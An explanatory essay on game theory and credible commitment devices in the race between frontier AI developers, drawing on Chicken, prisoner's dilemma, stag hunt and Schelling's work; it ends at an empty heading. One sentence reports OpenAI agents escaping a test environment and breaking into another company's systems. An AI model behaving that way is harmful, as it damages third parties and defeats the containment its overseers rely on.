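# Credible commitment devices in AI development races

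## What is a credible commitment, and why would an AI developer want one?

A commitment is a step someone takes now to fix what they will do later, or to change the consequences of doing otherwise. It is credible if the other side believes it because, when the time comes, the committer will have to carry it out or will be better off doing so. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and scholars have applied it mainly to wars, treaties and economic policy. In 2026 it became a practical matter for the AI industry, where a few companies keep going while each says it would slow down if the others did.

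Four American companies lead the race as *frontier developers*, companies that build the most capable AI models of their time: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). On 12 September 2026, leaders of all four endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The occasion was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Anthropic took on one part of the plan by itself, which was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. Limits on the rate of progress would wait until rival companies, and later governments, agreed to them. About six weeks later, Anthropic filed the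 prospectus for its share offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the company will not pace alone. He also found in it the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

Holding back would put a great deal of money at risk. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion expected to fall due by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is more than $100 billion a year, while sales at the end of October were running at about $81 billion a year.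 Anthropic has $131 billion in cash by Mowshowitz's count, but contracts on this scale make sense only if sales keep growing. Shareholders have also paid for growth. The company had a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Pacing would not eliminate all this, since a company that slows its research can keep selling its existing models. The danger is that it falls behind its rivals. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', which suggests that falling behind can hurt sales within months.

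Some observers doubt that AI companies need outside help to slow down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky as saying of the companies, "They could just stop." David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show that their appeals were a bid for rules that favor incumbents. Sinofsky is right that a company can stop. OpenAI paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The dispute is mainly about whether stopping alone would do any good. Anthropic, quoted by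 Lawfare, argues that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and might let the least cautious developers catch up.

An outsider can't easily distinguish a developer that would hold back if its rivals did from one that says so only because it sounds good, since both make the same public statements. A commitment that would hurt only the insincere developer would tell them apart. More usefully, it might also make it safe for a rival to hold back.

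### The vocabulary of games

A *player* is anyone whose choices affect the result and who cares about it, such as the buyer or seller in a house sale.

A *strategy* is a plan that covers every situation the player might face. "Take the motorway, and if the radio reports a jam before the bridge, leave at the next exit" is a single strategy for getting to work, even on days when there is no jam.

A *payoff* is a number that represents how much a player wants a given result, counting everything the player cares about. Someone who would pay up to $50 for a concert ticket and gets it for $30 has a payoff of 20. Payoffs need not be selfish or financial. If a developer's managers dread a catastrophe, their payoffs include that dread.

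A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. When the front rows stand up at a concert, everyone behind them stands too. Everyone standing is an equilibrium because anyone who sits down alone sees only the backs of other people. They would all see just as well, and be more comfortable, if everyone sat.

*Backward induction* is a way of solving a game with several moves by starting from the last one. Suppose a parent driving the family to the seaside threatens to go home if the children quarrel again. The parent values a quiet holiday at 10, a noisy one at 8 and none at 0. If the children quarrel, the parent has the last move and chooses between driving on, worth 8, and turning round, worth 0, so the parent drives on. The children can work this out, so they quarrel.

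The seaside trip also shows why Nash equilibrium alone is too weak a test. Suppose the children believe the threat and sit quietly. They expect to lose the holiday if they fight, and the parent loses nothing by keeping the threat in the plan, because the children never fight. Neither side can gain by changing course alone, so this too is a Nash equilibrium, even though the parent would not carry out the threat if the children did fight. Backward induction rules it out. Game theorists call the equilibria that survive *subgame perfect*, meaning that every player's plan would still be the best one at every point the game could reach, including those it never does.

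### Threats, promises and warnings

A *threat* is a statement of what one will do if the other side misbehaves, and a *promise* is a statement of what one will do if it behaves. A *warning* sounds like a threat, but the speaker is only reporting what they would want to do anyway. A driver who feels sick and tells the children, "I'll pull over if you get any louder," is giving a warning, and the children have every reason to believe it.

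Threats and promises are harder to believe because keeping them is usually against the interests of whoever made them. If it weren't, there would be no need to threaten or promise. Suppose one AI developer tells another that it will pause for six months if the other does too. Once the second developer has paused, the first can keep its word or use the six months to pull ahead. It will race if it would gain more from pulling ahead than it would lose by breaking its promise. The second developer foresees this, so it doesn't pause. This can happen even if both would have preferred a six-month pause to a race and the first meant what it said, because the temptation to break the promise comes later.

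A *commitment device* is a contract, law, machine, sunk investment or delegation that changes this last step. Suppose the parent has arranged to lose 9 by driving on after a quarrel. Driving on is then worth 8 minus 9, or minus 1, and turning round is worth 0, so the parent would turn round. The children know this and keep quiet, so the parent keeps the holiday and never incurs the penalty. A penalty works only if it is larger than what the owner of the device would gain by going back on the commitment. Taking the choice away also works, for example by handing the wheel to a grandfather who never wanted to go to the seaside. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did most to develop this line of thought, collected many examples of such devices.

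Oddly, a player can do better by having fewer options or by facing a penalty. But the device that makes a threat believable also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose a grandfather has committed to taking the family home if the children quarrel. If a wasp stings one child and he mistakes her yelp for a quarrel, the family goes home.

Fortune (2026) reported experts' view that no single company can "credibly" slow down on its own, because doing so would give up ground to less cautious rivals. Losing ground is a reason not to slow down, but it also makes a promise to slow down hard to believe, since everyone can see what the company would gain by breaking it.

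### Time inconsistency

A plan can fail even when nobody wishes its maker harm. A plan suffers from *time inconsistency* when it is the best one today but predictably won't be the best one later. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they expect that once families live on the plain, the government's best option will be to protect them. The government then pays for the defences. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used this case in 1977 to argue that governments often do better under fixed rules than by choosing the best policy each time.

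An AI developer can face the same problem. Suppose it writes a rule in January that it will withhold any model that fails a certain safety test, and in June a model fails. By then the company has spent money on training, a rival's product is on sale, and the managers who wrote the rule may have left. Even people who thought the rule was wise when it was written may now think that releasing the model is the best choice.

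A developer may also have a good reason to drop the rule, such as learning that the test was faulty. The government on the flood plain, by contrast, learnt nothing that it could not have predicted. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer is responding to new evidence or giving in to a temptation it could have predicted, and people inside the company may find it hard too. A pledge that cannot be revised would bind the company to its mistakes, but allowing revisions also leaves room to give in to temptation.

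### Holding back, and answering a rival

A developer can make two kinds of commitment. A *self-restraining* commitment binds the developer's own conduct whatever anyone else does, such as withholding a model that fails a test or letting evaluators in. A *rival-directed* commitment binds its response to what a competitor does, such as holding back if the competitor holds back or retaliating if the competitor races.

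Anthropic has done some of each. Its offer to embed outside evaluators is self-restraining, since it did not wait for others to match it. Earlier, in June 2026, it published something closer to a rival-directed promise. As heise online's *Skynet scenario* describes, Anthropic wrote that if systems for a worldwide brake on AI existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other frontier developers verifiably did so. This is a forecast of the company's own behaviour under two conditions, and it adds no penalty for continuing to race.

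The two kinds of commitment affect a rival differently. Suppose a developer promises to hold back no matter what, and its rival fully believes the promise. If the rival was racing only because it feared being overtaken, it can relax, but if it was racing to win, it now has an opportunity. Pausing alone carries this risk, and making the promise more credible gives such a rival a better opportunity. Unconditional restraint may still be worthwhile, because it removes one developer's contribution to the danger, and a developer with a lead can hold back somewhat without being overtaken. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down by about as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that if they slow by more, those projects will overtake them.

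A rival-directed commitment gives the competitor a reason to hold back, because the developer's response depends on what the competitor does. But the developer has to do much more to keep such a commitment. It must find out what the competitor is doing and then go through with a response that may hurt the developer itself. Similar difficulties arise between states. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller considers how a country could avert attacks on its AI projects by defending them, threatening to punish an attacker, or offering reassurance and rewards for leaving them alone. Making threats credible is a central difficulty when an attack is small or deniable, since the victim may not know whom to punish. A company that suspects a competitor of secretly training a model has much the same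 problem.

It is also unclear what one AI company could threaten another with. The obvious candidate is "if you race, we race", but often that is only a warning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent giving the national version: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A developer that would race anyway doesn't need a commitment device to make that warning credible. It needs one for the other half of the bargain, the promise to hold back if its rival does. But if an all-out race is the worst outcome for both developers, each would rather give way than race a rival that refuses to hold back. "If you race, we race" is then a real threat, and the rival has reason to doubt it because carrying it out would hurt the developer that made it. Which half of the bargain needs the device therefore depends on how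 bad the developers think an all-out race would be.

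## Is the AI race a game of Chicken?

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to *hold* (hold back development or deployment) or *race* (continue at full speed), without first seeing the other's choice. Whether a developer would hold if its rival races depends on how it ranks the four possible outcomes. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Chicken | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
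| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to hold, A should race, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If A expects B to race, A should hold, because it gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so there are two Nash equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice. In one, A races and B holds, and in the other, B races and A holds. Both holding is not an equilibrium, because either developer could get 4 instead of 3 by switching to racing. This game is called *Chicken*, after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

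The table doesn't determine which developer gets to race. There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each developer leaves its move to chance, or at least the other can't predict it. Suppose B races with probability q. Then A's average payoff is 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q from holding and 4(1 − q) + 0q = 4 − 4q from racing. These are equal when q is one half, and only then is A willing to leave its own move to chance. So each developer races half the time, both race a quarter of the time, and each expects a payoff of 2.

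A worse crash makes both players more careful. If racing together were worth −8 instead of 0, each player would race one time in ten, both would race one time in a hundred, and each would have an expected payoff of 2.8. The players do better on average when the crash is worse, provided that both know how bad it is and end up in this equilibrium.

### Two small changes to the table

Now suppose racing together is worth 2 to each developer instead of 0, and nothing else changes.

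| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should race if B holds, as before, but now A should also race if B races, because getting 2 is better than getting 1. Racing is the best move whatever the other developer does, so both race and get 2, though both would have got 3 by holding. This game is called a *prisoner's dilemma*. As long as racing alone is better than holding together, the game is Chicken if racing together is worse than holding alone, and a prisoner's dilemma if racing together is better than holding alone but worse than holding together.

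Keep the 2 for racing together, and cut the lone racer's prize from 4 to 2.5.

| Stag hunt | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now wants to do whatever the other does. There are two equilibria, one where both hold and one where both race, but both developers do better if they hold. This game is called a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together. With these numbers, A should hold if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to hold. In the Chicken table, where racing together is worth 0, the smaller prize instead makes holding the best move whatever the other developer does.

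### What happens when one developer binds itself

Suppose A can bind itself before B chooses, and B sees the commitment and believes it. An *unconditional* commitment fixes A's move whatever B does.

| | A is bound to hold | A is bound to race |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | B races: A gets 1, B gets 4 | B holds: A gets 4, B gets 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | B races: A gets 1, B gets 4 | B races: both get 2 |
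| Stag hunt | B holds: both get 3 | B races: both get 2 |

In Chicken, a developer gains by committing to race and loses the prize to its rival by committing to hold. If both commit to race before either learns of the other's commitment, both get 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, a commitment to race changes nothing, because everyone already expected racing, and a rival will exploit a commitment to hold. The stag hunt is the only one of the three games in which a commitment to hold leads the other developer to hold too. Someone who urges one company to pause first and someone who replies that this would just help its competitors may be assuming different payoff tables.

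A conditional commitment does better. If A will certainly hold when B holds and race when B races, then in all three games B gets 3 by holding and no more than 2 by racing. The difficulty is getting B to believe this. In the stag hunt, A would want to respond this way even without a commitment device. In the prisoner's dilemma, A needs a device to make its promise to hold credible. In Chicken, A also needs one to make its threat to race credible, and the device would have to reduce A's payoff from giving way by more than 1.

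### The case for each game

People usually describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies similar reasoning to companies: if they all neglect safety to gain speed, they keep roughly the same places in the race but build riskier systems. Most of the formal models are about countries. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other.

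A report from RAND, an American policy research organization, shows what determines whether the race is a game of Chicken. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less weight to safety. It assumes that one of them will certainly build artificial general intelligence, AI that can stand in for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military importance. Speeding up improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country speeds up, both receive lower payoffs to represent the risk of catastrophe.

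Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 2, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of winning from a half to three-quarters. The expected gain from speeding up is then a quarter of the difference between 10 and 2, or 2 points. If the shared cost is 1, speeding up alone gives 7, holding together 6, speeding up together 5 and holding alone 3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 3, holding together still gives 6, but speeding up alone gives 5, speeding up together 3 and holding alone 1, so the game is a stag hunt. In general, the RAND model gives a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up is larger than the shared cost and a stag hunt when it is smaller, though the report's title describes only one of these cases.

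*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion using the probability of disaster. In its model, nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If somebody does, the winner may lose control of it, and then everyone suffers. Otherwise the winner gains as much as the loser loses. The game is a stag hunt once the chance of losing control exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also argues that a race between states is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma.

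Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow the sides to be unequal. They assume that a winner who races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all race and speed counts heavily, their formulas imply that racing is the only equilibrium until a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, and above that each country holds back whatever the other does. Doubling the model's technological uncertainty, which makes speed matter less to who wins, lowers those thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one country is ahead, the leader can hold back while the laggard races. This looks like the outcome of Chicken, but the countries' positions in the race determine who holds back, and neither has to bind itself.

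Papers that do bring in Chicken often use it to describe *brinkmanship*, a confrontation in which each side risks disaster to make the other back down. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes the game that way. *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018) gives the example of two countries that have each built a superintelligence but not released it, and don't know whether it would be safe. The essay predicts that such standoffs will be rare, because countries usually have many chances to coordinate while they develop a technology. It also says that a rational player in Chicken should expect to cooperate, but this doesn't follow, because a player who is sure that the other will hold back does better by racing.

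*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, links Chicken to brinkmanship, the prisoner's dilemma to races for better capabilities, and the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices. In the paper, a language model matched 604 strategic risks from a catalogue to six standard games, and each risk fitted about three games on average. Because the model could choose several games for each risk, this is weak evidence about how common each game is, but it does show how easily a verbal description can fit more than one game.

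### How much danger does a second racer add?

Abraham and colleagues' model can never produce Chicken, because the whole shared cost arrives as soon as one country speeds up, so joining a rival who is already racing adds no danger. They acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. With the numbers above, suppose the first racer adds a cost of 1 and the second adds another 3. A country then gets 7 if it races alone, 6 if both hold, 3 if only its rival races and 2 if both race, which makes the game Chicken. Speeding up gains a country 2 points, which is more than the cost the first racer adds but less than the cost the second adds.

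An essay in TIME listed this extra danger among the differences between the AI race and an ordinary arms race. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows how much depends on it. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which in turn builds better AI. In Conitzer's model, a player gains 1 by starting this process and does expected damage r to both players. Suppose the damage from two players adds up. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when r is 0.75. When r is 1.5, neither player should start, whatever the other does. When r is 0.25, both should start and both are better off for it, so there is no reason to restrain them. Game theorists call a game *Deadlock* when both players prefer racing together to holding back together. The laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has that structure in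 each round, before the accumulated risk of disaster is counted.

Conitzer then supposes that two attempts are no more dangerous than one, because either all such systems would escape control or none would. With r at one and a half, the game becomes a stag hunt. He compares it to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but if one is already doing so, the other may as well enjoy some too, since a single candle would burn down a house that flammable. Conitzer thinks habit could trap people in the bad equilibrium, where both light candles, if small candles had always been safe and the shops suddenly sold only large ones.

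Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that greater danger doesn't slow anyone down in a winner-takes-all race that is already under way. Each side suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision about when to deploy. This is persuasive if the rival will deploy regardless. If the rival would respond to restraint by holding back too, then restraint reduces the danger, and the size of the catastrophe does affect the decision.

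None of these versions is a game of Chicken, and making the disaster worse isn't enough to change that. Suppose each racer has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. One racer creates a 20% risk, and a second raises it to 36%, adding only 16 points. For the race to be Chicken, the second racer generally has to add more danger than the first, so the case for Chicken depends more on the danger of competition than on the danger of the technology. Competition could add that much danger if it makes developers careless. A developer with a comfortable lead might have time for tests that it would skip with a rival close behind. If a lone racer had a 2% chance of causing a disaster and two close competitors had a 20% chance between them, the second would add 18 points.

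### Whether the players believe it

A danger affects the game only through what the players believe about it. Suppose A thinks racing together is worth 0, B thinks it is worth 2, and each knows the other's view. B will race whatever A does. A would rather hold and get 1 than race and get 0, so A gives way, even if A is right about the danger. A player in Chicken therefore benefits from seeming unafraid. In a stag hunt, admitting fear can help, because a rival will feel safer holding if it knows that the other player doesn't want to race either.

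The heads of the leading companies say they believe in the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, while Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. These estimates alone don't determine which game the companies are playing, because that also depends on how bad they think disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the essay's threshold rises from 10% to 50%. One commenter pointed out that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may put a very high value on building it quickly. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that people take the danger more seriously, but these don't show how a developer weighs disaster against victory.

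### How decisive is a lead?

Losing the race may be a setback or a disaster. In the prisoner's dilemma table, raising the lone holder's payoff from 1 to 2.5 turns the game into Chicken, because holding alone is now better than racing together. Lowering the lone racer's payoff gives a stag hunt, as before. So if being second is tolerable, the prisoner's dilemma can become either game. A player would benefit from committing to race in Chicken, but from committing to hold in a stag hunt.

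Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race uses "enmity" to measure how bad a player considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. An enmity of 0.4 means that the player considers it 40% as bad (*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). If enmity is 1, a player has nothing to gain by giving way, which rules out Chicken. Tan assumes that the second country to reach artificial general intelligence gets almost nothing, and proposes sharing the prize as one way to stop the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people may overestimate what a country would gain by winning, and that racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

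How much a company loses by holding alone also depends on how long it holds. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants regulators to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic evidently thinks it can survive a short delay alone, so its payoffs for that step can't be those of the prisoner's dilemma table, where holding alone is always a mistake. Its payoffs for a longer delay could still match the table. Anthropic might also have wanted these six weeks even without rivals, if the model wasn't ready.

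### More than two developers

The race has at least four leading companies in the United States, and others in China. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) cites Schelling's argument that restraint gets harder as the number of players grows. If the gain from misbehaving and the total harm are both fixed, each of N players bears only about 1/N of the harm it causes. This applies to some of the damage AI could do, but not to a disaster that ruins everyone, because each developer would lose as much in a race of four as in a race of two.

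Adding players doesn't necessarily make Chicken more dangerous either. Suppose there are four developers. A lone racer still gets 4, racers get 0 if two or more race, and holders get 3 if nobody races and 1 if anyone does. In the mixed equilibrium, each developer races about 21% of the time, and the chance that two or more race is about 19%, compared with 25% for two developers. Each developer races less often because more rivals might be racing. One developer that has bound itself to race can make the other three hold.

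The stag hunt does get harder with more rivals. Suppose one racer spoils the benefits of holding for everyone else, and the payoffs are otherwise those in the stag hunt table. A developer should still hold only if it is at least two-thirds sure that nobody else will race. If it has three rivals that decide independently, it therefore needs to be about 87% sure that each will hold, compared with two-thirds sure for a single rival.

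## How did Schelling think a player could bind itself, and has it worked for states?

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Thomas Schelling recalled that he got the idea of binding oneself in graduate school, from reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, where he kept seeing the idea in practice. He set it out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), using the sale of a house as one of his main examples.

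A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. The seller knows this, so the buyer achieves little by announcing that he won't go above $16,000. Suppose he has made an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to accept. Any forfeit above $4,000 would work, because $4,000 is what the buyer gains by getting the house for $16,000.

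Before the bet, the buyer's freedom to pay more was only a freedom to give in, and the seller could exploit it.

Schelling also saw how the seller might escape. The seller can offer the third party $100 to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party collects nothing from a sale at $16,000, so it is better off taking the $100. The buyer could guard against this by betting with so many people that the seller can't afford to deal with them all, or by betting with a firm whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

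### Giving up options, messages and authority

A player can also remove its option of giving way. Schelling used the old example of an army that burns the bridge behind it in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. An enemy who expects the army to retreat has a reason to advance. With the bridge gone, the army can only fight, and the enemy has to decide whether it wants a battle. The enemy then has what lawyers in accident cases call the "last clear chance" to prevent a collision. The commitment works only if the enemy learns that the bridge is gone while it can still stop.

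A player that makes it hard for itself to retreat can also bind an ally. Chiang Kai-shek, who led the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island threatened by the mainland Communists. The troops could hardly have left under fire, so Chiang would have had to defend the island. The United States would probably have had to help him, although it had never wanted a commitment to Quemoy.

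Burning a bridge works better for preventing a rival's advance than for forcing the rival to reverse it, which Schelling called *compellence*. A driver can keep others off a road by parking across it and waiting, but to clear away a car that is already there, he must drive at it too fast to stop in time while leaving the other driver enough time to move. He must also make clear how far the other car has to go and that he won't demand more once it has moved. A developer that wants its rivals to stop a race already under way faces this harder task.

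A player can protect itself from threats by cutting off communication. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the family, so Schelling suggested a law that would immediately confine the victim's friends and relatives, though he admitted it might be impractical. In a negotiation by post, a party who can't receive letters has an advantage, because nothing the other side writes can talk him out of his demand. But the other side has to know that he can't be reached, and he has to become unreachable before it commits itself to a threat. If he is just out of town when the threat arrives, the other side may have to carry it out.

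A player can also hand the decision to an agent. The house buyer might be working for a board of directors that has authorized $16,000 and can't meet again for months, so nobody can change the buyer's instructions in time. An agent may also have its own reasons to be stubborn. A motorist who threatens to sue over a dented car may not follow through, but an insurance company is more likely to because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

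Some governments have told their soldiers in advance to disregard orders to stand down. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilize after an armed attack even without an order from the government, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of 1940 told every soldier to regard any instruction not to fight as enemy propaganda. He thought both governments were mainly concerned with discipline and morale, but that such orders might also deter an attacker who knew about them. They would not deter an attacker who thought the government could take the decision back.

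### Reputations and small steps

A player that can't remove its option to retreat may still be able to bind itself by staking its reputation. A union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others, while an employer with a single plant and a single union can't make that argument. But as Schelling pointed out, this works only if outsiders learn both what the union demanded and what it accepted. If either is secret, the union can give way without hurting its reputation.

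The commitment must also be clear enough for everyone to recognize a retreat. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could, and did, interpret their obligations to the city as not requiring force against the wall. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this, since anyone who can choose between a strict and a lenient reading of a dangerous promise will be tempted by the lenient one. He also warned that a country would weaken its promises by making them over every small territory.

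Schelling's method of breaking a large promise into small ones reduces the need for trust. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second can keep the money instead, so neither wants to give first. If they take turns giving $10,000, neither risks much at a time, and each has a reason to continue because stopping would end the other's gifts too. For this to work, the promise has to be divisible, each side has to see what the other has done, and continued cooperation has to be worth more than the money saved by cheating once. The last gift still depends on trust because no other gift follows it.

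Threats can be divided as well. A donor government is unlikely to end all its aid over one misuse of funds, because that would hurt both countries. It can more believably threaten to cut a little after each misuse, and the first few cuts show that it means what it says.

The other side can also get around a threat in small steps. Schelling described a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades, until the parents are calling out not to swim too far. No step is much worse than the one before. This approach, known as *salami tactics*, works well against someone whose only threat is a large punishment.

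### Leaving something to chance

Some threats are so terrible that nobody would carry them out deliberately. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first edition 1960), Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead of a certain one. Suppose a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver is unlikely to persuade the hitchhiker by threatening to kill them both, but he can put both their lives at risk by pressing the accelerator to the floor and keeping it there until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window.

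This works because a car can go at speeds that are dangerous but probably not fatal. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it.

Schelling thought limited war could have the same effect between nuclear powers. The United States might not choose to destroy itself over a small Soviet advance, but fighting in Europe could grow into a nuclear war through panic, accident or misunderstanding, even if neither government wanted one. If a threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of such a war fails to deter the other side, both sides still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

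A government can't create this kind of risk just by announcing that the chance of war was 2% yesterday and is 7% today. It has to do something that makes events harder to control, and it must be unable to fully decide the final outcome. Otherwise, saying that it *may* go to war amounts to admitting that it may not. The threat is dangerous even when the other side gives in, because the car can crash while the hitchhiker is still reaching for the window.

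### Soldiers in Berlin and the doomsday machine

During the Cold War, the Western allies had about 12,000 troops, 7,000 of them American, in West Berlin, an enclave inside communist East Germany. That was far too few to hold the city against the Soviet army. Schelling asked what such a force could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that America could not gracefully stay out of a war that had begun with the deaths of its soldiers, so having troops there made America's promise to defend the city believable.

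Such a force is a military *tripwire*. Strictly, a tripwire sets off its response automatically, but in Berlin a president would still have had to decide how to respond to the soldiers' deaths. Schelling relied on honour and reputation to leave the president little choice. He didn't regard this as certain, and he criticized the usual idea that a tripwire either works or doesn't, when there is a range of probabilities in between.

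A *doomsday machine* would carry out a threat automatically, leaving no decision to a person. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet computer will set off enough nuclear explosions to destroy humanity if it detects an attack, and nobody can stop it. Kubrick had recruited Schelling as an adviser, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the introduction to his book on whether states bind themselves. The Soviets have switched the machine on but haven't yet told anyone when a rogue American general sends bombers to attack them. The machine can't deter the general because he doesn't know it exists, but his attack can still set it off.

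A secret bet about the house would be foolish for the same reason. The seller would keep asking for $17,000, and the buyer could no longer afford to pay it.

Some leaders have claimed that their response would be automatic without showing what would make it so. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the word "automatically". Schelling granted that this might intimidate someone a little, but he wanted America's threats to depend on something more reliable than guesses about a leader's temper.

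### How a commitment can go wrong

Both sides may commit themselves at the same time. Suppose the house buyer posts a binding offer of $16,000 on the same day that the seller posts a binding demand for $19,000. Neither can move, so they lose a sale that would have benefited both. Schelling noted that fear of this outcome may discourage people from committing themselves. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models bargainers who can back down if they accept a penalty. They either make compatible demands and agree immediately, or make incompatible ones, wait, and then accept the penalty and concede. A penalty that someone can bear therefore gives them a way out of the deadlock, but it also weakens the original commitment.

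A warning may not get through to the other side. In 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea toward the Chinese border, China tried to warn that it would fight rather than let them occupy the whole country. The Americans kept advancing, and China attacked. Schelling could not tell whether the Americans had missed the warning, misunderstood it or disbelieved it. China had also moved its army into North Korea in secret, which gave it surprise but gave up the chance to deter the Americans by showing them the army.

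The other side may also understand the commitment but doubt that it is irrevocable. Once a threat has failed, both sides would usually like to cancel it, so the Soviets could expect an American president to think again and give them what Schelling's children called "one more chance". But an opponent who expects a last-minute reprieve may be wrong, because the two sides may not find a way to cancel the threat without ruining the reputation of whoever made it.

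A threat can fail even when the other side believes it. "One more step and I shoot" stops someone only if they also believe that standing still will keep them safe. If they expect to be shot anyway, they may as well attack first.

### Do small forces deter attacks?

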